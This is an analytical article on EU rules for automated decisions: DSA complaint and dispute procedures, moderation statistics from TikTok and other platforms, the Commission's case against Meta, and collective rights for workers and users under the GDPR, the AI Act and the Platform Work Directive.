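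Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but need not follow its decision, and the user can still go to court. The photographer went to one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, which recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026, according to the body's *Transparency Report* (2026), so the picture was offline for at least two months.

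Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, whereas the DSA lets platforms automate removals and requires human involvement only if someone complains. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto question whether review can correct errors or prevent harm once the content has been removed. This depends partly on the content, since a post about an election loses value after the vote, while a photograph may be worth as much months later.

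Article 20(6) of the DSA also does not specify how much the human must do. Data protection authorities do not accept token involvement under the GDPR's similar wording, and regulators have good reason to read the DSA the same way. On a more lenient reading, software could draft answers to thousands of complaints while one qualified employee supervises.

Article 17(9) of the 2019 Copyright Directive requires services such as YouTube, which host large amounts of user-uploaded material, to offer a complaint procedure, and decisions to block or remove an upload "shall be subject to human review". Article 17 also encourages automated filters, because it makes these services liable for unlicensed works unless they do their best to keep them out. Poland challenged the article, and the CJEU upheld it in 2022 in case C-401/19, partly because of its safeguards. The court said that the need for safeguards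 is "all the greater" when an automated process interferes with a fundamental right. It also held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads violates freedom of expression, so later human review does not make such a filter lawful.

Small firms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA and from reporting to the database. The exemption covers companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of up to €10 million, unless they run a platform with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must still give users a statement of reasons. Someone banned from a small forum can therefore find out why, but has no right under the DSA to have the decision reviewed.

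### TikTok's figures from removal to reversal

In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Most of the statements concern product listings on Google Shopping, so the 43% figure is a poor guide to decisions about speech. TikTok's figures for the second half of 2025 are more useful because they cover almost every step of the process.

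| TikTok, July to December 2025 | Number | Per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on its own initiative | 258.7 million | 1,000 |
| Fully automated decisions (estimate) | 235 million | 910 |
| Complaints decided | 15.4 million | 60 |
| Complaints that succeeded, fully or partly | 7.1 million | 28 |

The total comes from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which examined the first reports that platforms had to submit in a common format. The paper also found that TikTok had marked 91% of its database records as fully automated, and the estimate applies this share to the total. The complaint figures come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tabulates the same reports.

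A person may have taken part in about 90 of every 1,000 initial decisions at TikTok. If someone there read every complaint, and all the complaints concerned automated decisions, a person saw another 60. People were therefore involved in at most about 150 of every 1,000 decisions, and software alone handled the rest. Out-of-court disputes hardly change this total. All the very large platforms together reported 14,989 of them for the half-year, which is one for every 17,000 TikTok decisions even if every dispute had been about TikTok.

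TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU at the time. If they had handled only complaints for 125 eight-hour days, each would have had 34 a day, or 14 minutes per complaint. If they had also handled the roughly 23 million decisions that were not fully automated, they would have had just under six minutes per case. Checking all 259 million decisions would have left 51 seconds for each, without breaks. This is a good argument for the DSA's approach, since TikTok had enough moderators to give every complaint a proper human review, but not every removal.

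The time available depends on staffing, however, and TikTok has been cutting moderators. It reported 6,354 for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. In that half-year, it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

### What reversals reveal

In the second half of 2025, the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. Over a longer period, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million internal appeals, about 30% of them leading to a reversal. Polish job centre staff changed 0.6% of their program's results. That rate is not directly comparable with the platforms' rates, because platforms review only decisions that someone has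 disputed, often with good reason. The reversals are strong evidence that complaining can change the outcome, but they do not show whether a person or software changed it, or whether the new decision was right.

Reversal rates differ widely between platforms. SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions people complained about, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%, compared with 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube. A rate above 90% may mean that the software makes poor decisions, or that sellers get their listings back once they supply a missing document. YouTube's low rate could reflect accurate removals or reviewers who are reluctant to reverse them. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose the outcome of any of them.

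YouTube also reported receiving seven million complaints and issuing 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit such complaints and then, if they continue, to stop processing their complaints for a time. This gives reviewers more time for other people's complaints. But YouTube itself decides whether complaints against it are unfounded, and the number of suspensions is high enough that a regulator ought to check a sample.

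TikTok's reversals are hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok says later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, which would mean about 24 errors per 1,000. Yet complaints led to 28 reversals per 1,000 decisions, even though people complained about only 6% or so of decisions. If both figures measured the same thing, the people who complained would have found more errors than existed. Some of the reversals probably concerned decisions made by moderators, or reports of harmful content that TikTok had first rejected. Complaint reviewers may also be more lenient than the staff who check accuracy. Whatever the reason, the accuracy figure is poor evidence that TikTok correctly treated the people who didn't complain.

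Nobody knows how many of the 940 decisions per 1,000 that users did not contest were wrong. If 1% were, complaints corrected most of TikTok's errors, but if 10% were, 94 errors remained, more than three times as many as TikTok reversed. Many of these users may have had no complaint to make, such as spammers who know why their posts were removed. Others may not have known that they could complain, or may have thought it pointless. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that, according to Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, account holders describe their attempts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. The organisation has documented more than 360 cases in EU countries this year, but these come mostly from people with a reason to be unhappy, so they are not evidence of how the average user feels. Independent moderators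 could estimate how many uncontested removals were wrong by deciding a random sample of them again.

Even a perfect complaint system would not change the platforms' rules. According to the European Commission, platforms base 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms and conditions. For example, a reviewer can notice that software misapplied a nudity rule to a photograph, but the photographer has no say in what the rule is.

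### Winning by default

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, and concludes that users "prevail almost six times out of seven". This makes independent review look far more effective than it is. The Appeals Centre, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, breaks down its own decisions from April 2025 to March 2026:

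| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, without the disputed content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of these cases overall, but 59% of those in which the Appeals Centre could review the content. In the cases it could not review, the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days. The 85.5% figure for all dispute bodies probably also includes many such default decisions.

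Default decisions are especially common in disputes over suspended accounts. The Appeals Centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but could review the content in fewer than 150, and found for the user in 35% of those. Meta supplied the content for fewer than 100 of over 4,600 Facebook and Instagram suspensions. According to the Appeals Centre, platforms sometimes say that they cannot find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. A default decision does not bind the platform, so Meta can ignore both the request for evidence and the decision, and the account stays closed.

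Platforms may also fail to implement decisions based on a full review. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online, and the Appeals Centre agreed with them in 68% of the cases where it reviewed the content. It knows of only "a handful" of these decisions that the platforms have implemented. Under the five-part test, its reviewers have the competence to judge a case, but they often lack the information they need and always lack the authority to change the outcome. Decisions also take 65 days on average. The Appeals Centre has an interest in showing that people need its services, but its complaint about missing evidence is plausible because the default decisions also make its work look ineffective.

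Many users may not know that dispute bodies exist. The Appeals Centre received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months. It wants all platforms to mention dispute bodies more clearly in their messages to users. Demand is growing where people find out about them, and there were nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

### How reliable the records are

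The European Commission expected the common reporting format to allow checks of the platforms' reports against the database. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for eight social media platforms and 630 million statements of reasons. Both sources cover the same decisions and should agree, but for several platforms they differ widely.

| Platform | Own-initiative decisions in the database | In the platform's report |
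|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records on automation are no better. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X recorded nearly all of its decisions as made without automation and on the day the user posted the content, which the researchers consider implausible. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn also described much more automation in their reports than in the database. The overall figure of 43% is therefore probably too low for social media, though errors by the marketplaces could skew it in either direction.

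TikTok's place in the sequence changes less than one might expect if the total is the database's 169 million decisions instead of 259 million. The share of decisions that people complained about rises from 6% to 9%, and the share that could have reached a human rises from 15% to 18%. The main finding, that no person ever looked at most decisions, holds with either total.

Poor records also affect individual users. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies of the database. Trujillo and colleagues summarise this early research as showing that platforms often chose vague categories and cited their terms of service without naming the provision. A user who receives an equally vague statement cannot tell what to argue in a complaint. More complete records would show how often platforms use software and how often they reverse their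 decisions, but outsiders still couldn't check whether those decisions were right without access to the posts, which the database does not contain.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it preliminarily concluded that Facebook and Instagram users who appealed could not explain why they disagreed or provide evidence. This is a basic failure, because a reviewer who receives no argument has only the information the software had. On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that it had made Meta's promises to change this legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box for complaints and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook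 and Instagram moderation* (2026). It must also let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta avoided a fine on these points.

The changes would have helped Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. His Instagram accounts for a podcast and an equipment rental service disappeared in May 2026, after Meta had blocked his Facebook account. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he had not submitted any. The founder of an arts platform in Hamburg paid for subscriptions that promised access to human support, but spoke to a person only once, and that person could not help.

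A text box does not guarantee that anyone will read what a user writes in it. Meta said in March 2026 that people would play a central role in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against account deactivation. But it did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guaranteed human oversight of appeals, or how an appeal could work if the same automated system assessed it. Repro Uncensored now wants Meta to explain who will examine the new attachments and what part automation will play. It also wants the Commission to press for deadlines for restoring accounts.

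The Commission could have used the case to establish what Article 20(6) requires of human reviewers, but the commitments it described concern the complaint form. It told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. It currently has no proceedings open on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures.

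## What groups, unions and associations can do

Unions and associations can sometimes challenge the rule behind a decision. A Facebook user who wins a complaint gets back only one post or account, and the platform goes on applying the same rule to everyone else, most of whom never complain. Biber gives a theoretical reason for allowing collective challenges. Software that scores people bases each score on what similar people did in the past. A lender's model may give a low score to an applicant who has never fallen behind on her payments because other borrowers with the same kind of job and address did. Biber concludes that the outcome "will never be a personal decision but a social one", and that the law must therefore protect collective interests as well as individual ones.

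"Never" is too strong, because a program that compares a claimant's income with a fixed limit, as Trelleborg's does, uses no information about other claimants. But the argument does apply to scores learned from past cases, such as those of the Dutch childcare model. Biber also argues that such decisions need human input, but doubts that human oversight alone is enough. That doubt is justified, because employees who review one application at a time cannot see how the model treats a whole group.

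### A disadvantage that nobody can prove alone

Suppose a delivery company has 1,000 riders, 200 of whom care for young children. Every week it lets the 400 riders with the highest scores book their shifts first, and the score rewards working late on Fridays and Saturdays. If caring for children made no difference, 80 of those 400 riders would be carers, but only 40 are. The other 360 come from the 800 riders who don't care for young children.

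The carers have lost 40 places, but nobody can tell which carers lost them. Of the 160 outside the top 400, 120 would have been there anyway, so each of the 160 can show only a one-in-four chance that she lost a place because of the rule. That will not convince a court that asks what probably happened to her. Human intervention will not help her much either. A conscientious reviewer will find no error to correct, because the company counted her shifts correctly and used the same formula for everyone.

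EU equality law helps her if most of the carers are women. She could point out that 20% of carers get early booking, compared with 45% of other riders, and the company might then have to justify its score. But the company has these figures and she doesn't. She may not know any other riders, since people who work through an app often have no shared workplace. An association that can collect data from hundreds of riders, or demand it from the company, has a much better chance of finding the pattern.

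Software can also harm a group without making a decision that anyone could contest. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A driver who accepts such a ride keeps her rating, so she has nothing to appeal. A union could ask the company to stop counting refusals made for safety reasons.

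Organisations do not always represent everyone they speak for. A riders' union whose active members work every weekend might well defend a score that disadvantages carers. Collective rights therefore work best alongside each person's own right to complain.

### From information to co-decision

The collective channels in EU law differ mainly in what they oblige the organisation using the software to do. If a group has a right to information, the organisation must tell the group about the software. Consultation means the organisation must hear the group's views before it decides, but can then ignore them. A right of complaint lets the group take a decision or practice to an authority, a court or the organisation's own complaint service. Under co-decision, the organisation cannot go ahead until the group agrees or a neutral body settles the dispute.

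| Provision | Who can use it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | People whose data an organisation plans to use, or their representatives | Consultation, but only "where appropriate" |
| GDPR, Article 80 | Non-profit bodies active in data protection | Complaint |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers and their representatives | Information |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody by right; a recital suggests involving affected groups | No binding right |
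| Digital Services Act, Article 86 | Non-profit bodies that a user authorises | Complaint |
| Representative Actions Directive | Consumer organisations that a member state has approved | Complaint |
| Platform Work Directive | Mainly the representatives of platform workers | Information, consultation and complaint |

None of these provisions gives a group the power to decide jointly. Article 35(9) of the GDPR let Amsterdam set aside its Participation Council's advice, and it also allows a controller to limit consultation to protect commercial interests or security. In 2017 the data protection authorities asked controllers to record their reasons if they consult nobody or go against the views they hear. That record is useful to an inspector, but the controller need not publish it, so the group may never learn that there was an assessment.

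Before employers use a high-risk system in the workplace, Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires them to tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. The paragraph does not require employers to explain which data the system uses or how it weighs that data. The final text is clearly weaker than the European Parliament's 2023 proposal, which would have had employers consult the representatives with the aim of reaching an agreement. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, also notes that the Act imposes fewer obligations on deployers than on providers.

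An EU directive of 2002 partly makes up for this by giving employees' representatives in larger companies the right to be consulted on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in the organisation of work. A company might argue that a new scoring tool changes only how managers measure the work, not how they organise it. These rights also do not help the woman whom the hotel chain's screening tool rejected, because job applicants have no works council.

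The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 has to cover the groups a system is likely to affect, but only recital 96 mentions consulting them. It suggests that deployers "could" involve their representatives, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The Parliament's 2023 version would have given representatives six weeks to respond. The duty to carry out an assessment applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank will therefore have to consider how its credit model might harm borrowers but will not have to consult any of them, and an ordinary private employer will not have to carry out an assessment at all.

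Groups have stronger rights once the software is in use. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such bodies to act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022, in a case that a German consumer federation had brought against Meta, the Court of Justice held that a body acting under this option need not identify a particular victim and can act for a category of people. A body could therefore challenge the delivery company's score on behalf of riders with children, if the data processing broke the GDPR and national law allows such actions. But it would need the riders' authorisation to claim damages. A union may also have to show that it is active in data protection, or work with a digital rights group that is.

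Article 86 of the Digital Services Act lets platform users authorise a non-profit body to exercise their rights. Platforms must give priority to complaints from these bodies, which could help a photographer who doesn't have the time or the English skills to argue with Facebook. But the body has no more say over Facebook's nudity rule than the photographer does.

The Representative Actions Directive comes closer to solving the problem of proof. Approved organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice or to award consumers compensation. To get an order stopping the practice, they don't need the consumers' authorisation, and they don't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. The directive covers breaches of many laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. If a lender's employees sign 10,000 refusals a year without reading them,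 an organisation could challenge the whole practice in one lawsuit, and the court could order the lender to disclose evidence about how its staff work.

But the directive protects only consumers, such as people who borrow from a bank or buy insurance. It does not cover riders, job applicants or benefit claimants in their dealings with employers and public authorities. The families in the Dutch childcare scandal could not have used it against the tax authority.

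Some national laws go further than EU law. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. This gives works councils a share in the decision, although many smaller firms do not have one. Since 2021, German works councils that have to assess an AI system can also call in an expert. In the same year, Spain gave workers' representatives in all companies a right to information about algorithms that affect working conditions, but no veto.

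### How the Platform Work Directive works

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) is the strongest collective model in EU law because it combines several of these rights. It applies to companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, partly through an app or website, and that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

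Most of the directive's rules on algorithms cover systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform cannot escape them by having an employee confirm the software's result. That loophole is the main weakness of Article 22 of the GDPR. The directive also bans some uses of data outright, even with human review. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data about workers while they are neither working nor offering to work, or predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union or going on strike.

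The protections for individuals apply, for example, when software flags a rider for suspected fraud and recommends closing her account. A human must decide whether to close it. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the closure takes effect, and provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts with her. She or a representative can request a review, and the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the closure infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or stopping its use, so her complaint can also protect other riders.

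A Human Rights Watch survey in Texas suggests how much a proper decision could matter. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers surveyed said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. That would mean roughly 150 workers in every 1,000 were deactivated by mistake. These are American workers' own accounts, and the rate in Europe may be different.

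The directive does not specify how carefully the human must consider an account closure. It requires platforms to have enough staff for oversight and evaluation, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, an important safeguard that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives overseers. But the text does not expressly extend these guarantees to the employee who closes an account, or require someone else to carry out the review.

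The deadline to rectify an infringement can also fall before the deadline to reply to a review request. Suppose the platform closes the account on 1 March and the rider asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply. But it must rectify an infringement within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", and if "the decision" means the closure, that deadline is 15 March. A national law could solve this by counting the two weeks from the end of the review.

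### What workers' representatives gain

Before a platform introduces a system, it must give workers' representatives detailed written information about it, including the main parameters and their relative importance. The platform must seek the views of workers and their representatives for its data protection impact assessment, and must give the representatives the result. The GDPR's duty to seek views is weaker because it applies only "where appropriate". The platform must also consult the representatives on decisions likely to lead to a new system or to substantial changes in how a system is used. The representatives can choose an expert to help them if they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate.

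At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions taken or supported by the software affect people's working conditions and equal treatment, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take the steps needed to avoid discriminatory decisions, which can mean changing the software or no longer using it.

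These rights suit the delivery company's 200 carers well. Their representatives could see how heavily weekend evenings count towards the score, have an expert estimate who would lose places, and object before the system starts. If the company went ahead, the evaluation should reveal that only 20% of carers get early booking. But the system ranks people every week, and the first evaluation could be two years away. If carers miss out on 40 places each week, they could lose 4,160 early bookings by then.

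The company may also reject the representatives' advice. Unlike Amsterdam's council, however, the representatives can take part in court or administrative proceedings over a breach of the directive, as can other organisations with a legitimate interest. Judges can order the platform to disclose confidential evidence, and fines for breaking the rules on algorithms can reach the GDPR's upper limit. Platforms must also let the people who work through them contact each other and their representatives privately, which helps riders who would otherwise never meet.

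Much of what riders and their organisations can do depends on whether the riders count as workers. The requirement that a human close accounts also covers self-employed people. So does the right to reasons and a review, except for those who count as "business users" under a 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints. On data protection matters, organisations that represent only self-employed people can receive information about the systems and the results of evaluations, and can request reviews. But they have no right to take part in the two-yearly evaluation, to be consulted under the directive or to have a paid expert.

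A platform with 5,000 riders on self-employed contracts and 100 office staff might argue that it has too few workers to have to pay for an expert. The directive's presumption of employment is meant to prevent this. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The presumption could therefore give many more people collective rights, but riders who are genuinely self-employed will still have only the narrower rights.

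### Four countries met the deadline

All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), published by the news site EUobserver. A Hungarian report based on EUobserver's survey (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. They may have missed a late Lithuanian law, or the two counts may use different standards for a complete law.

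According to Haász, about ten more countries had finished consulting employers and unions or published work plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. France's labour minister had announced that France would be late.

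Until Germany passes a law implementing the directive, a rider in Berlin cannot sue a platform under it for failing to consult her representatives. German courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to implement it "swiftly, fully and effectively".

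The Commission can take governments that miss a directive's deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. That judgment came more than three years after the deadline, so this procedure is unlikely to help riders quickly. Stawiska also reports unions' warnings that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The platform work directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for reducing the protection platform workers already have, but a government could give another reason.

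### What unions have achieved in court

Unions won their best-known case against an algorithm without any of these new rights. Deliveroo in Italy ranked its riders by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times, on weekend evenings. On Mondays, the best-ranked riders could book shifts from 11 a.m., others from 3 p.m., and the rest only from 5 p.m., when few good shifts were left. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours before a shift lost points, whatever the reason.

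Three unions belonging to the Italian confederation CGIL sued Deliveroo. On 31 December 2020 the Bologna court ruled that the company's ranking of riders discriminated indirectly, because it treated a rider who was on strike or ill the same as one who simply stayed at home. Deliveroo made exceptions for some accidents and technical faults, and the court took this as proof that the company could distinguish between reasons when it wanted to. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling.

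Italian equality law lets unions sue over collective discrimination when the victims cannot be identified directly, so the unions did not need to find a rider who could prove which shifts he had lost because of the ranking. Once they had shown facts that suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it. The court could therefore decide on the rule without establishing how it had affected each rider's working week. This is the clearest European example of a collective lawsuit addressing a harm that individual review would have missed, although Deliveroo had already stopped using the booking system by the time of the judgment.

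Italian unions later used a weaker right, the right to information, in the same way. A 2022 law required employers to inform workers' representatives about automated systems, and in 2023 a court in Palermo found that Foodinho had acted unlawfully towards a union by withholding that information. Information is the weakest grade of influence, but a union can do more with it if a court will enforce the right to receive it.

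Unions have also used individuals' rights collectively. Britain's App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access by collecting evidence for their union. The Amsterdam District Court rejected this argument in 2021, but the question is topical again because the Data Omnibus would let companies refuse requests they can show to be abusive.

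Workers who pool their data can learn things that a single access request would not reveal. One driver's records show what she earned per trip, but not whether the company pays others more for the same work. Researchers at the University of Oxford worked with drivers and union organisers in the United Kingdom, where the law on access comes from the GDPR, to analyse 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers. They found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which adjusts fares and pay from trip to trip, drivers' pay fell, the company's share rose, and pay became less predictable and more unequal. The analysis revealed this pattern without any driver having to show that a particular trip was underpaid. The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and someone had to gather and clean their data, which few unions can afford to do regularly.

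Organisations can also bring many small complaints to a regulator at once. More than 170 French drivers complained about Uber to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, which took their case to the French data protection authority. The case passed to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In January 2024 the Dutch authority fined the company €10 million, partly for making it needlessly hard for drivers to request their data. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine of that size gives other platforms a strong financial reason to check how their employees close accounts, even in countries that have not implemented the directive.

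These successes come mostly from food delivery and ride-hailing, where workers have organised around visible apps, and from organisations able to pay lawyers and data analysts. They show what collective action can achieve, but not how often it succeeds. An office worker whose shift-planning software slowly shortens her breaks may have no campaign to support her and no legal case to bring.

### Algorithmic management outside the platforms

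Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers, has spread well beyond apps. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October survey of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" in the EU. It found that 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. Nearly half of the employers surveyed distrusted AI for staffing decisions.

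The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing laws leave gaps in ordinary jobs. The Platform Work Directive does not apply to them, and the AI Act does not cover software outside its definition of AI. A system can also comply with the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. This last gap is the most important because it concerns the content of decisions. A warehouse operator that lawfully collects accurate data and explains its calculations can still demand more parcels per hour than people can safely pack. Aloisi and De Stefano cite research by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, linking algorithmic performance monitoring to job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family life. This link does not prove that monitoring is the cause, since employers may more closely monitor jobs that were already stressful.

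In December 2025 the European Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management in the workplace. According to Pape, the directive should ensure transparency, human oversight and data protection, and give workers information and consultation. The Commission included algorithmic management as one of five areas in its plans for a broader Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reports that 12 trade unions and 22 employer organisations at EU level replied to a first consultation. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and asked how to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protect employees from excessive monitoring.

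According to Pape, the employers' organisation BusinessEurope warned against measures that could undermine social dialogue or harm competitiveness through excessive regulation. It also considers job quality in Europe generally good and hard to measure. These objections concern EU rules on job quality as a whole, so they do not address the case for regulating algorithms. A more specific objection would be the burden on small employers. A restaurant with 12 employees that rents a scheduling app cannot easily assess how software it did not write treats part-time staff. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible for software they buy and vendors to be accountable for its flaws. That division is sensible if vendors must give small employers the information they need.

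In its January reply, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management. In July it welcomed the second consultation but objected that the Commission was still considering non-legislative options, which ETUC thinks would not bring the change workers need.

Leaked drafts suggest that the Commission has since chosen binding rules. *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (Euronews, 9 December 2026) reports that a draft would ban algorithms from dismissing workers and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes drafts that would also stop employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities, with possible exceptions for safety. Member states would have to keep algorithmic management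 proportionate and consult unions and employers' groups. The proposal is due on 15 December, and the Commission can still change the text.

The right to request a review could matter more than the ban on automated dismissal. Under the ban, a manager could still sign whatever dismissals the software recommends. A union could request a review of the system's effect on a whole workforce, without needing a dismissed employee to start it. The review's value would depend partly on who carries it out and whether the employer must suspend the system in the meantime, as Aloisi and De Stefano propose for harmful systems.

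They also want collective bargaining, not just consultation, to cover both the introduction and the design of such systems. If an employer tells a union about a system shortly before installing it, the union has little chance to influence the design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This is encouraging evidence against the fear that participation makes firms less competitive. But the sample is very small, and Germany's tradition of works councils may make consultation easier there than elsewhere.

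Even if the Commission meets its date, workers will have to wait. It proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At that pace, member states would have until the end of 2031 to put a directive proposed this month into national law.
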